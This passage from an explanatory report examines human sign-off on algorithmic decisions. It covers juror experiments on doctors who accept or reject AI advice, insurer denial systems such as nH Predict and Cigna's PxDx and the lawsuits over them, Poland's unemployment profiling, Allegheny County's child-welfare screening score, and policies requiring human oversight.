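| Rejected advice, gave standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Rejected advice, gave nonstandard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In the 2020 experiment, a doctor scored 1.22 points higher for giving a dose the AI had recommended than for giving the same dose against the AI's advice, whether the dose was standard or nonstandard. Giving the standard dose raised the score by 0.68 points, so agreeing with the AI had nearly twice the effect of following standard care.

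Tacconelli and colleagues say that their American results replicate the earlier ones, and the four decisions do rank in the same order. But agreement with the AI added only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. German adults gave less weight to agreement with the AI than to standard care. German physicians were the most lenient group and rated accepting the AI's advice about equally for either dose.

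Nearly all of the averages are above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants did not see even the doctors who rejected the AI's advice as clearly unreasonable. The treatment harmed the patient in every version, so the doctors who accepted the AI's advice had accepted bad advice. Participants still judged them more kindly than those who had rejected good advice. Approving a bad output therefore seems to give the signer some protection, which counts against a simple version of the moral crumple zone, in which the signer takes all the blame for the machine's error.

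### The incentive to agree

A doctor's risk of losing a lawsuit depends on how likely the patient is to come to harm as well as on how jurors would judge her, and these experiments measure only how jurors judge. The results suggest that a doctor who cares only about lawsuits should usually agree with the AI, but she can be safer rejecting advice she believes is harmful. Suppose she is confident that a recommended dose is dangerous. If she accepts it, the chance of harm is 10 per cent, and she would lose 30 per cent of the resulting lawsuits. If she rejects it, the chance of harm is 2 per cent, but she would lose 60 per cent of the lawsuits. Her overall risk is 3 per cent if she accepts the dose and 1.2 per cent if she rejects it.

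That reasoning protects a radiologist less when she doubts a warning, because accepting a false alarm rarely causes an injury worth suing over. Suppose she dismisses 1,000 warnings, each with a 2 per cent chance of being right. She will miss 20 bleeds. If all 20 patients sued and the brain-bleed percentages were her odds of losing, she would lose about 15 cases, compared with 11 for the same 20 misses without AI. If she accepted all the warnings, she would lose none, but 980 patients would have follow-up tests they didn't need. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that such caution causes patients anxiety and discomfort and raises healthcare costs for everyone else.

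Rewarding a doctor for agreeing with an AI tool can help patients while the tool is more accurate than she is. But the incentive remains if the tool gets worse. It also makes her approval less informative, because the hospital can't tell whether she agreed with the output or was only protecting herself.

### Who gets the machine's share of the blame

Bernstein's and Tobia's participants judged only the doctor. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Each participant judged two of four scenarios, which included a fake kidnapping and a loss of data but no malpractice case. About 36 per cent of participants gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault,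 and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

When participants who had blamed the AI could no longer do so, its share of the blame did not always go entirely to the company. In 27 to 73 per cent of these cases, depending on how one counts, some of it "leaked" to the user or the victim. Some leakage needn't mean that jurors think worse of the user. If a juror gives the AI 20 per cent of the blame and the company and the user 40 each, removing the AI and keeping the other two equal raises both to 50.

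Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. The victim could collect the full compensation, minus the victim's own share, from any defendant at fault. This would protect patients but could be hard on the person who signs off. If a jury found a careless doctor 10 per cent at fault and the developer 90 per cent, the patient could collect everything from the doctor, whose insurer would then have to pursue the developer.

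The user's share of responsibility also depends on who else people are considering. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants saw the developer as an important cause of the harm despite its distance from the event, and so attributed less of the harm to the human user. Causing harm is not the same as being liable for it, but jurors might blame a doctor less if the developer is also a defendant.

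Surveys about medical errors mostly find that people hold the doctor responsible. *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care* surveyed 500 people, and more than 80 per cent said that a mental health professional who worked with an AI would be responsible for a medical error. Asked who should make sure that the AI was safe, 45.8 per cent chose the company that made it and 27 per cent chose the professional. Many people therefore seem to hold the professional responsible for errors even when they expect the company to prevent them.

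*From Assistance to Autonomy* (Dina, Tent and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier surveys in which the public mainly held physicians responsible, while physicians were more likely to name developers and institutions. But in *Doctors’ perception on the ethical use of AI-enabled clinical decision support systems*, a study from Singapore, 22 doctors (73 per cent) said that doctors are liable when they follow an AI's antibiotic recommendation. Physicians in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* also accepted final responsibility, but pointed out that they don't control how the systems are designed or how they work.

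### When people blame the organisation

Other evidence shows people blaming the hospital. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that participants held a hospital more responsible, and were more likely to complain or take legal action, when an injury involved AI than when it involved only a human doctor. A second study, described by Cambridge Judge Business School, compared three arrangements: the AI did the task under limited oversight, produced an output for a doctor to review, or contributed to a doctor's independent assessment. Participants blamed the hospital significantly less, and were less likely to complain, when doctors made their own assessment.

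Reviewing a finished output is ordinary sign-off, so a hospital that wants to avoid complaints has a reason to involve its doctors more deeply. It may instead be tempted just to describe their involvement more favourably. The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process.

A survey about workplace safety documents gives more direct evidence on how human review affects blame. Tilo (2026), in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*, reports that TRADESAFE, a company that sells safety equipment, polled 514 American workers in industries such as manufacturing and construction. They read about a safety procedure that contained a mistake and was randomly described as written by a person, drafted by an AI and reviewed by someone, or drafted by an AI without review. When the unreviewed draft led to a serious injury, 56 per cent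 blamed company leadership or the safety department, and 9 per cent blamed the employee who handled the document. Leadership and the safety department together got 49 per cent of the blame for the human-written version and 39 per cent for the reviewed draft.

Review therefore reduced the organisation's share by 17 points, as critics of sign-off would predict. Tilo gives the employee's share only for the unreviewed draft, so we can't tell whether those points went to the reviewer. The article also doesn't explain how TRADESAFE recruited its respondents, and the company has a commercial interest in making employers worry about safety. Its vice president, Herbert Post, wants a named person to sign off each procedure. But 74 per cent of company leaders said that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted documents, compared with 23 per cent of safety professionals, so some leaders may be relying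 on reviews that never happen.

### From a questionnaire to a real claim

Participants in these experiments read a short description and answer alone. Real jurors hear competing experts and deliberate, which could change the results. Discussion might correct a naive belief in AI or strengthen the majority's view. In the double-reading experiment, a majority of 12 randomly drawn participants would initially side with the patient about 95 per cent of the time in the single-read version and about 47 per cent in the double-read version. The difference between the two versions could therefore be much larger for juries than for individuals.

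Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, but Tobia and colleagues argue that what a jury would probably decide still influences the size of a settlement. Radiologists are particularly exposed to claims about missed findings. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports an analysis of nearly 400,000 cases in which 71.3 per cent of radiology claims involved diagnostic errors, compared with 27.6 per cent in other specialties. Radiology payments from 2010 to 2025 averaged $344,197.

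Insurers and hospitals usually pay these sums, so a doctor who loses a case may spend little of her own money. Her premiums may still rise, and American insurers must report what they pay on a doctor's behalf to a national database that hospitals check when hiring. A juror's verdict on the doctor is therefore better evidence of who will be held responsible for an error than of who will pay for it.

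Too few cases have been decided to check the experiments against. Tacconelli and colleagues used a hypothetical case because, they say, there are not yet enough real negligence cases involving medical AI. Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* also describes the case law as thin. It predicts that courts will reason as they have in lawsuits over electronic health records, where they looked mainly at how the doctor interpreted the software's output and acted on it. If so, a doctor who wrote down why she rejected a warning would have more evidence to show the court than one who only clicked "approve".

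## Insurance doctors who sign algorithm-guided denials

Medical directors at American health insurers decide whether the company will pay for care that another doctor has ordered. If they refuse, the patient pays or goes without. A wrongful denial saves the insurer money unless the patient appeals and wins. The medical director's signature also lets the insurer say that a doctor made the decision.

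### Frances Walter's 16.6 days

In 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. She had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to Medicare. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired NaviHealth to manage nursing home care. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained records of her claim.

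NaviHealth used a program called nH Predict. A staff member entered the patient's diagnosis and answered questions such as how much trouble the patient had eating with a spoon. The program searched a database of 6 million patients for similar people and produced a six-page report, which included an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. For Walter, it estimated 16.6 days.

NaviHealth's assessments of whether she still qualified for coverage cited this figure repeatedly. Two days before the denial, one of its medical directors cited it again and said she had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Payment ended on the 17th day. She lived alone, and medical notes from that month show that she was in severe pain and couldn't dress, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help.

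More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of treatment. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. Security Health Plan declined to discuss the case, citing privacy law. Ross and Herman report no consequences for the medical director.

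The director could presumably have read Walter's notes and supported a longer stay, but had no say in what the program predicted. The program estimates how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that some people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance. Their early departures shorten the forecasts for others.

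An average length of stay is a poor deadline for discharge, even when it is accurate. If the stays of patients like Walter were spread evenly around 16.6 days, about half would have lasted longer. NaviHealth runs the program when a patient arrives, so the forecast also couldn't reflect how well she had recovered since. The forecast might have been a sensible reminder to examine her around day 16, but it was not evidence that she was ready to leave.

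### A budget of days

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, bought NaviHealth in 2020. According to internal documents that Ross and Herman saw, NaviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing home stays within 3 per cent of the forecast length. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1 per cent. These targets came after Walter's denial, so they can't explain it, but they show how a company can leave staff free to disagree with a forecast while discouraging them from doing so.

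The case managers gather the records, run the program and recommend either more care or a denial. One of NaviHealth's physicians then makes the final decision. The target limits how far a case manager's patients, as a group, can exceed the total days the program forecasts. One case manager had 27 patients, including a man with a forecast of 17 days. If all 27 had the same forecast, the total would be 459 days, and a 1 per cent target would leave fewer than five extra days between them, not enough for one patient who needed another week. The 3 per cent target would have left nearly 14. Patients who left early, for example because they had to go back to hospital, would have freed up days for the rest.

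The *Amended Complaint* (2024) in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who deviated from the forecasts. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, told STAT that NaviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. She recalled that when a 78-year-old man couldn't manage the stairs at home after knee surgery, a manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to go up and down on his bottom.

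NaviHealth said that the target was one of several measures, that missing it only led supervisors to look for reasons, and that it didn't apply to any individual patient's care. This may be true of the written policy, but a case manager who has used up her extra days has a reason not to ask for more, even if nobody mentions the target when discussing a particular patient. A target like this can affect even someone who thinks the forecast is nonsense, unlike automation bias, which affects people who trust a forecast too much.

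The targets Ross and Herman describe applied to case managers, not to the physicians who made the final decision. The targets did not formally limit the physicians' judgment, but physicians depended on case managers to argue for longer stays, and the targets discouraged those arguments. Some case managers still complained in 2021 that physicians had overruled them and cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company was not aware of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read every document.

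NaviHealth also required a physician's sign-off for some approvals. Until November 2023, its frontline staff had to send rehabilitation requests for most permanent nursing home residents to a physician. Two current and former employees said the physicians usually denied them. The company disputed this and said the cases needed a physician because they were complex. It later let frontline staff approve more of them.

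There is a reasonable case for forecasting how long patients will stay. For decades, nursing homes made money by keeping patients as long as possible, and most people would rather recover at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. Several former employees found nH Predict helpful for understanding what patients would need, but objected to how managers used it. In a 2022 paper, NaviHealth's parent company reported average savings of more than 20 per cent per episode of care, but that figure doesn't show how much of the care that was cut was unnecessary.

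### What the signature does for the insurer

UnitedHealth told STAT that "adverse coverage decisions are made by medical directors", who apply Medicare's criteria, and that it does not use the tool to deny care. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* quotes a NaviHealth spokesman as saying the forecasts were "estimates only". Humana, another insurer that used NaviHealth, said that only physicians issue its denials.

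In a narrow sense, physicians probably do make the final decision, because Medicare law requires a physician's review before such a denial. But they can still follow the algorithm's forecast every time. Determining how much the forecast mattered would require knowing how often physicians departed from it and what happened to employees who argued against it.

UnitedHealth says its medical directors decided properly, which makes the algorithm's forecast look like background information. The patient then has to prove otherwise from records that the company holds. So the signature shifts a burden onto the patient, and the signer may face no blame. Critics of sign-off usually worry about a different outcome, in which the company blames the signer for the machine's mistake.

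The insurer has little reason to blame its own doctors. The patient's contract is with the insurer, and the medical directors act on its behalf, so showing that one of them was careless would not normally free the insurer from liability. A software developer has more reason to blame a hospital doctor, because the doctor works for someone else.

Patients can appeal a denial, but a successful appeal may not help them for long. One former case manager told STAT that NaviHealth typically issued another denial three or four days after a patient won. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, had to win every appeal to keep his coverage. He won two in 2022 and lost the third. He went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with what turned out to be bacterial meningitis, though this sequence doesn't prove that the denial made his illness worse. NaviHealth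 said that repeated denials can happen when an obstacle to discharge has gone, or when it disagrees with the outside reviewer.

### The lawsuit over who decided

Families of several patients sued UnitedHealth and NaviHealth in November 2023. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of Lokken's rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The suit names three companies and no doctors, but it leaves room for up to 50 unidentified defendants.

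In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents had said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the court could consider whether the company had kept its word. UnitedHealth's main defence is that doctors did make the decisions.

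The company wanted the court to begin with the narrow question of whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians for the patients named in the suit. A magistrate judge refused, and in March 2026 she ordered it to hand over documents on whether it had designed the program to replace physicians' decisions. She also ordered it to produce records, going back to November 2017, of how it paid, evaluated and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors. If those records show that staff could not safely disagree with a forecast, the claim that doctors made the decisions will be much harder to defend.

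UnitedHealth does not have to produce the program's source code, data and rules, or the medical guidelines behind it. This makes sense for a contract claim about who decided, because replacing the physicians with a forecast would break the promise however accurate the forecast was. But as a result, the plaintiffs may win without anyone in court examining whether 19 days was a reasonable estimate.

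The order cites a 2024 Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict. This fits the plaintiffs' account, but UnitedHealth brought in a new manager for these claims along with the software, and either change could have raised the rate.

Their best-known figure, a 90 per cent error rate, is weaker evidence. It is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint also says only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. That would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals out of 10,000 denials, with nothing known about the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Still, the reversals suggest that the first physician's review often missed something important.

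The case is moving slowly, and the court has not yet ruled on whether the physicians' review was genuine. In its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, UnitedHealth Group called the central allegation false and said that lawyers had not yet questioned any fact witnesses under oath. The company wants to add a defence that bars claims challenging regulator-approved rates. In its *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the Estate of Gene B. Lokken replies that the request comes too late and that members overpaid for a claims review they never got. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for a class action.

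### Cigna's batch signatures

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum investigated another insurer, Cigna. Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checks each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepts for particular illnesses. If the procedure doesn't match the diagnosis, the system marks the claim for denial. The system follows a list that people at Cigna wrote and doesn't learn from data or predict anything, so it isn't AI in the usual sense.

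A Cigna doctor then signs the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours.

The speed was part of the business case. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. According to former executives, an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Reviewing these claims properly would therefore have cost more than continuing to pay them. The arrangement was profitable only if doctors signed denials without opening the files, whereas other sign-off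 arrangements may start out careful and turn into rubber-stamping later.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for certain routine screenings and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims. But he said that Cigna had a right to deny them and that everyone gains when insurers refuse to pay for unneeded care. Nobody outside Cigna seems to know how many claims the system approves, so the 1.2-second figure covers only the denials.

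One of the denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 blood test had found a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna said the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer disagreed seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Few patients go this far, and Cigna expected only 5 per cent to appeal a PxDx denial.

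ProPublica published the names and denial totals of three medical directors who signed denials, one of whom had denied 121,000 claims in two months. But the defendant in court is Cigna. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October patients asked a federal court in California to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people.

### Would a rule about who decides have helped?

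California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, to decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and it may not base its output solely on data about groups. The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer couldn't avoid it by pointing out that PxDx is only a list.

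California already allowed only licensed professionals to make these denials, and many other states required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejected it on medical grounds. Cigna built PxDx while such rules were in force, and met the requirement for a doctor by supplying a doctor's signature. A former executive who helped conceive PxDx said the company's lawyers approved the plan.

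The duty to consider the patient's history would matter more, since nobody can do that in 1.2 seconds. If a regulator had enforced it, Cigna would have had to hire many more doctors or go back to paying small claims, and at $135 a claim it would probably have paid. But California already required insurers to investigate claims thoroughly, and Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" denials would find it difficult to comply with that state's law. Yet PxDx had by then been running for more than a decade. Reviewing a patient's records also may not change the decision, since a doctor who did look at van Terheyden's records on appeal repeated the denial.

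SB 1120 would probably have done less for Walter. She lived in Wisconsin, and states have little power over Medicare Advantage plans, as the plaintiffs in the Lokken case found. A medical director had already given an opinion on her recovery, so even if the law had applied, the insurer could have said that the director considered both her condition and the forecast. She would still have needed a judge to find that the conclusion was speculative. The law also doesn't mention performance targets, so it wouldn't directly stop an insurer from setting the kind that NaviHealth introduced later.

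Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers like hers to base these decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that a forecast alone cannot justify ending payment and that a clinician must reassess the patient first. But a court had already ruled in 1987, in *Fox v. Bowen*, that nursing home patients were entitled to an individual assessment, and Walter's insurer still stopped paying on day 17. Ross and Herman note that Medicare's fines usually make little difference to an insurer's finances, and that Medicare rarely uses its stronger penalty, a ban on enrolling new members.

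Some newer state laws go further than California's SB 1120. A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent judgment. A Texas law from the same year bars the use of automated systems to make such a denial "wholly or partly" and lets the state's insurance commissioner audit their use. The word "partly" could cover a physician who cites a forecast as a reason to stop payment, although an insurer would reply that the forecast only informed the decision. There seems to be no public record of a penalty under the California law so far.

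A regulator enforcing any of these laws could start with the insurers' own records. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx claims each had handled, and NaviHealth tracked how far its case managers' patients deviated from the forecast. Dividing the denials by the hours worked would show whether a doctor had time to read the files, which a signature on a denial letter doesn't show.

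## Officials who may override a risk score

Public agencies have more cases than they have the money or staff to handle, and some use scores to decide who comes first. They usually leave the final decision to an official. Clerks in Poland's job centres almost never changed the computer's result, but staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, often overrode the score, including in many cases where it was wrong.

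### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles. People in profile I, supposedly the most employable, could get help finding a job and a few other services. People in profile II could get the widest range of help, such as training and subsidised jobs, if there was money for it. People in profile III had no right to any regular programme, and optional programmes were hardly available. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 2 to 5 per cent of unemployed people ended up in profile I, two thirds in profile II and around 30 per cent in profile III.

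Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, explain how the system worked. The software already held the answers to eight of its 24 questions, such as age and gender. A clerk interviewed the person and chose the other 16 answers from fixed lists. Each answer, or combination of answers, earned between 0 and 8 points. The software, which involved no machine learning, weighted and added the points, compared the result with fixed cut-offs and proposed a profile, which the clerk could accept or change.

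Clerks changed just under 1 profile in 100, according to early statistics cited by AlgorithmWatch. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put the figure below 4 per cent. Clerks mostly lacked the time to think about each case, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. They also had to justify a profile only if they changed it, so keeping the computer's profile was always less work.

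A low override rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because nobody knows how many of the profiles were wrong. Some clerks also influenced the result through the answers they entered. A clerk who wanted a man to get training could record him as more willing to adapt, then accept the resulting profile II, which would appear in the statistics as agreement. Clerks therefore had more control than the override rate shows, but the ministry couldn't see their objections.

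The ministry kept the scoring rules secret, arguing that unemployed people would cheat. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court and eventually published them. Poland's state auditors found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in profile III. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work.

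The legal challenge that ended the scheme was much narrower. The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not a minister, should have decided which personal data the system could use. The government then abolished profiling. The clerks' power to change individual results seems to have played no part in the outcome.

### A fault in Allegheny County

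Hotline staff in Allegheny County take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on hundreds of pieces of county data. The first version estimated each child's chances of removal from home and of another hotline call, and displayed the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

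Some time after the launch, it emerged that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs. Deliberately giving hotline staff false scores would have been unethical, so the fault was a rare opportunity for research. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores staff saw up to December 2017 with recalculated ones. It excludes calls over which staff had no discretion, leaving 11,802 referrals.

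| Referrals | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All, before and after launch | about 45% |
| Removal score of 18 or more when correctly calculated, before launch | 58% |
| The same group, after launch | 71% |
| Labelled "mandatory" on screen | 66% |
| Wrongly labelled "mandatory" on screen | 57% |

The rise from 58 to 71 per cent shows that staff paid attention to the tool. But they declined to investigate 34 per cent of the cases labelled "mandatory", and 43 per cent when that label was wrong. The gap between right and wrong labels must be larger than these nine points, because the 34 per cent includes cases with wrong labels.

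Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest. Their suspicions seem to have been sound, because social workers who visited these families opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. When the displayed score was too high, staff clearly corrected for it only at the top of the scale.

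This study is good evidence against the idea that officials blindly follow scores, but the test was fairly easy. A "correct" score is the one the tool would have produced from the right data, and staff could look up much of that data themselves. A worker who found several earlier referrals in the records had reason to doubt a score of 4. The study can't show whether staff would notice when the tool worked as designed but was still wrong about a family. Most of the displayed scores were also right or nearly right.

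De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have discovered the fault if the screen had displayed the tool's inputs, which implies that the workers didn't discover it. Most participants in the heart-sound experiment also didn't realise that the AI had broken down, though they rejected some of its bad recommendations.

### Why the staff behaved differently

The two override rates aren't directly comparable. The Polish figure covers everyone with a profile, while the 34 per cent covers only families with the highest scores. The tools also worked differently. For most calls, the Allegheny tool displayed a number and the worker still had to make a decision. Polish clerks received a decision that would take effect unless they objected, which probably made it easier to accept.

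De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute much of the hotline staff's success to their access to other information. The staff had the call itself and the county's records. Polish clerks spoke with unemployed people in person, but much of what they learned went straight into the questionnaire. The clerks also had no obvious way to tell when a profile was wrong. The law said that help should be "appropriate" to a person's needs, but the ministry had never checked whether the profiles reflected those needs.

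Experience may have helped too. The hotline staff had learned to make these decisions without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. But experience can't be the whole explanation, because Polish clerks had also chosen whom to help before 2014. About 90 per cent of unemployed people then belonged to a priority group, so the official categories hardly narrowed the choice.

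The role of supervisors seems more important. In Allegheny, a supervisor had to agree before a worker could set aside a "mandatory" label, so the two shared the decision. In Poland, a clerk changed a profile alone and worried about what a supervisor might say later. Although getting approval takes effort, Allegheny staff clearly corrected scores that were too high only at the top of the scale, where they needed approval. Extra work evidently doesn't always prevent overrides, and fear of taking the blame alone may be a stronger deterrent.

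None of this is certain, because De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past decisions and couldn't change one feature of the system at a time, and the two agencies differ in many other ways. *How context matters*, a 2025 article on the Polish system, makes the related criticism that earlier research focuses on people's cognitive limitations.

### Removal as a stand-in for danger

Staff in both places could reject a result, but they couldn't change what the score measured. Allegheny's tool estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). This differs from the probability of harm, because some children suffer serious harm that no official discovers, and courts presumably remove some children who would have been safe at home.

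Suppose two children, Anna and Ben, each have a 10 per cent chance of serious injury. Anna's mother relies on public clinics and benefits, so officials see the family often, and judges remove 12 in 100 children in her situation. Ben's parents use private doctors, and judges remove 4 in 100 children in his. A perfectly accurate forecast of removal would put Anna's risk at three times Ben's. A hotline worker could disregard Anna's score, but she couldn't learn from it that the difference came from how closely officials watched the two families. She also couldn't make the tool predict injuries instead.

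Removal has advantages as a target. A court order for removal is always recorded, whereas many injuries are not, and a judge has looked at the evidence. The county has known for years about the objection that the tool just predicts the child-welfare system's own decisions, and its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) addresses it. Any measurable target will be imperfect, but hotline staff have to work with the one that the county and its researchers chose.

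After the period that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, the county introduced a second version of the tool in December 2018 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, list the target outcomes among the major changes. The tool appears to no longer predict further calls, since the county's later descriptions of the target mention only removal. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents the tool as still in use, but says that it estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". If the tool still predicts removal, the page doesn't tell readers that removal is used as a proxy for harm.

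The tool has also faced accusations of discrimination. *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports an analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union that found higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that, after the launch, the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Both findings could be right, because the gap between the two groups could have narrowed but remained large.

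In Poland, the target had even less to do with the people being profiled. Internal documents show that the ministry adjusted the formula to put about 20 per cent of unemployed people in profile I, 60 per cent in profile II and 20 per cent in profile III. It did not statistically analyse their needs or their chances of finding work. It later changed the proportions to 15, 70 and 15 per cent, and estimated that this would affect the profiles of hundreds of thousands of people. Neither parliament nor the public knew about these quotas.

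Some of the questions were also strange. One asked what people could do to improve their chances of finding work, and the ministry's handbook treated any answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" as a good sign. The options included working without a contract, although Polish law requires a written one. Clerks could move a person from profile III to profile II, but they had not been told about the quota, so they could hardly object to it.

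At the ministry's invitation, staff and managers from eight job centres helped write the questions and decide how many points each answer was worth. But some of them thought that many people in profile III had registered only to get health insurance, and so saw little wrong with excluding them from help. Giving officials a say in the design doesn't guarantee that anyone will speak for the people the system affects.

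### What the affected person can question

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on human oversight usually focuses on whether the judge, doctor or caseworker exercises sound judgment, when it matters more whether the person subject to that judgment can understand, question and reshape the decision. By the time an official sees a case, someone has already turned need into a predicted cost, or risk into a probability. Ji adds that even researchers who study how people can reverse an unfavourable result usually take what the system predicts for granted.

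The Polish scheme illustrates Ji's point. Unemployed people had no right to know how the system worked, challenge its result or demand that a human intervene, although many complained through administrative law. Suppose a woman with a chronic illness was placed in profile III. Knowing which answers would have earned her a better profile might have helped her get round the system, but her real objection would have been that her illness was a reason to give her more help. The most a conscientious clerk could have done was make an exception for her.

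Ji's article is a philosophical argument with no new data. Its claim about the literature has exceptions, such as *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), which studied how fair a process seems to the people subject to its decisions. But people can find a process fair without having any power over it, so this kind of research only partly answers Ji.

The argument is harder to apply to a child-welfare hotline. Staff decide whether to investigate before anyone visits the family, and a parent who got advance notice could hide evidence or frighten the child. The child is also affected, and may need the investigation that the parent would want to stop. It makes more sense for parents and people who grew up in care to question the choice of target before a county adopts a tool. Job centres have less reason for secrecy. Ji wants institutions to record the assumptions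 behind a recommendation and let people revisit decisions, and both would have been possible in Poland.

### Green's review of oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, 8 pieces of official guidance and 10 documents about American risk scores, including Allegheny's. Twenty restrict purely automated decisions, as EU data protection law does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines precisely what that means.

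Green first finds that people mostly can't do what these policies require. In several parts of the United States, judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining a prediction can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green also sees a contradiction when an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then expects the same staff to correct its predictions.

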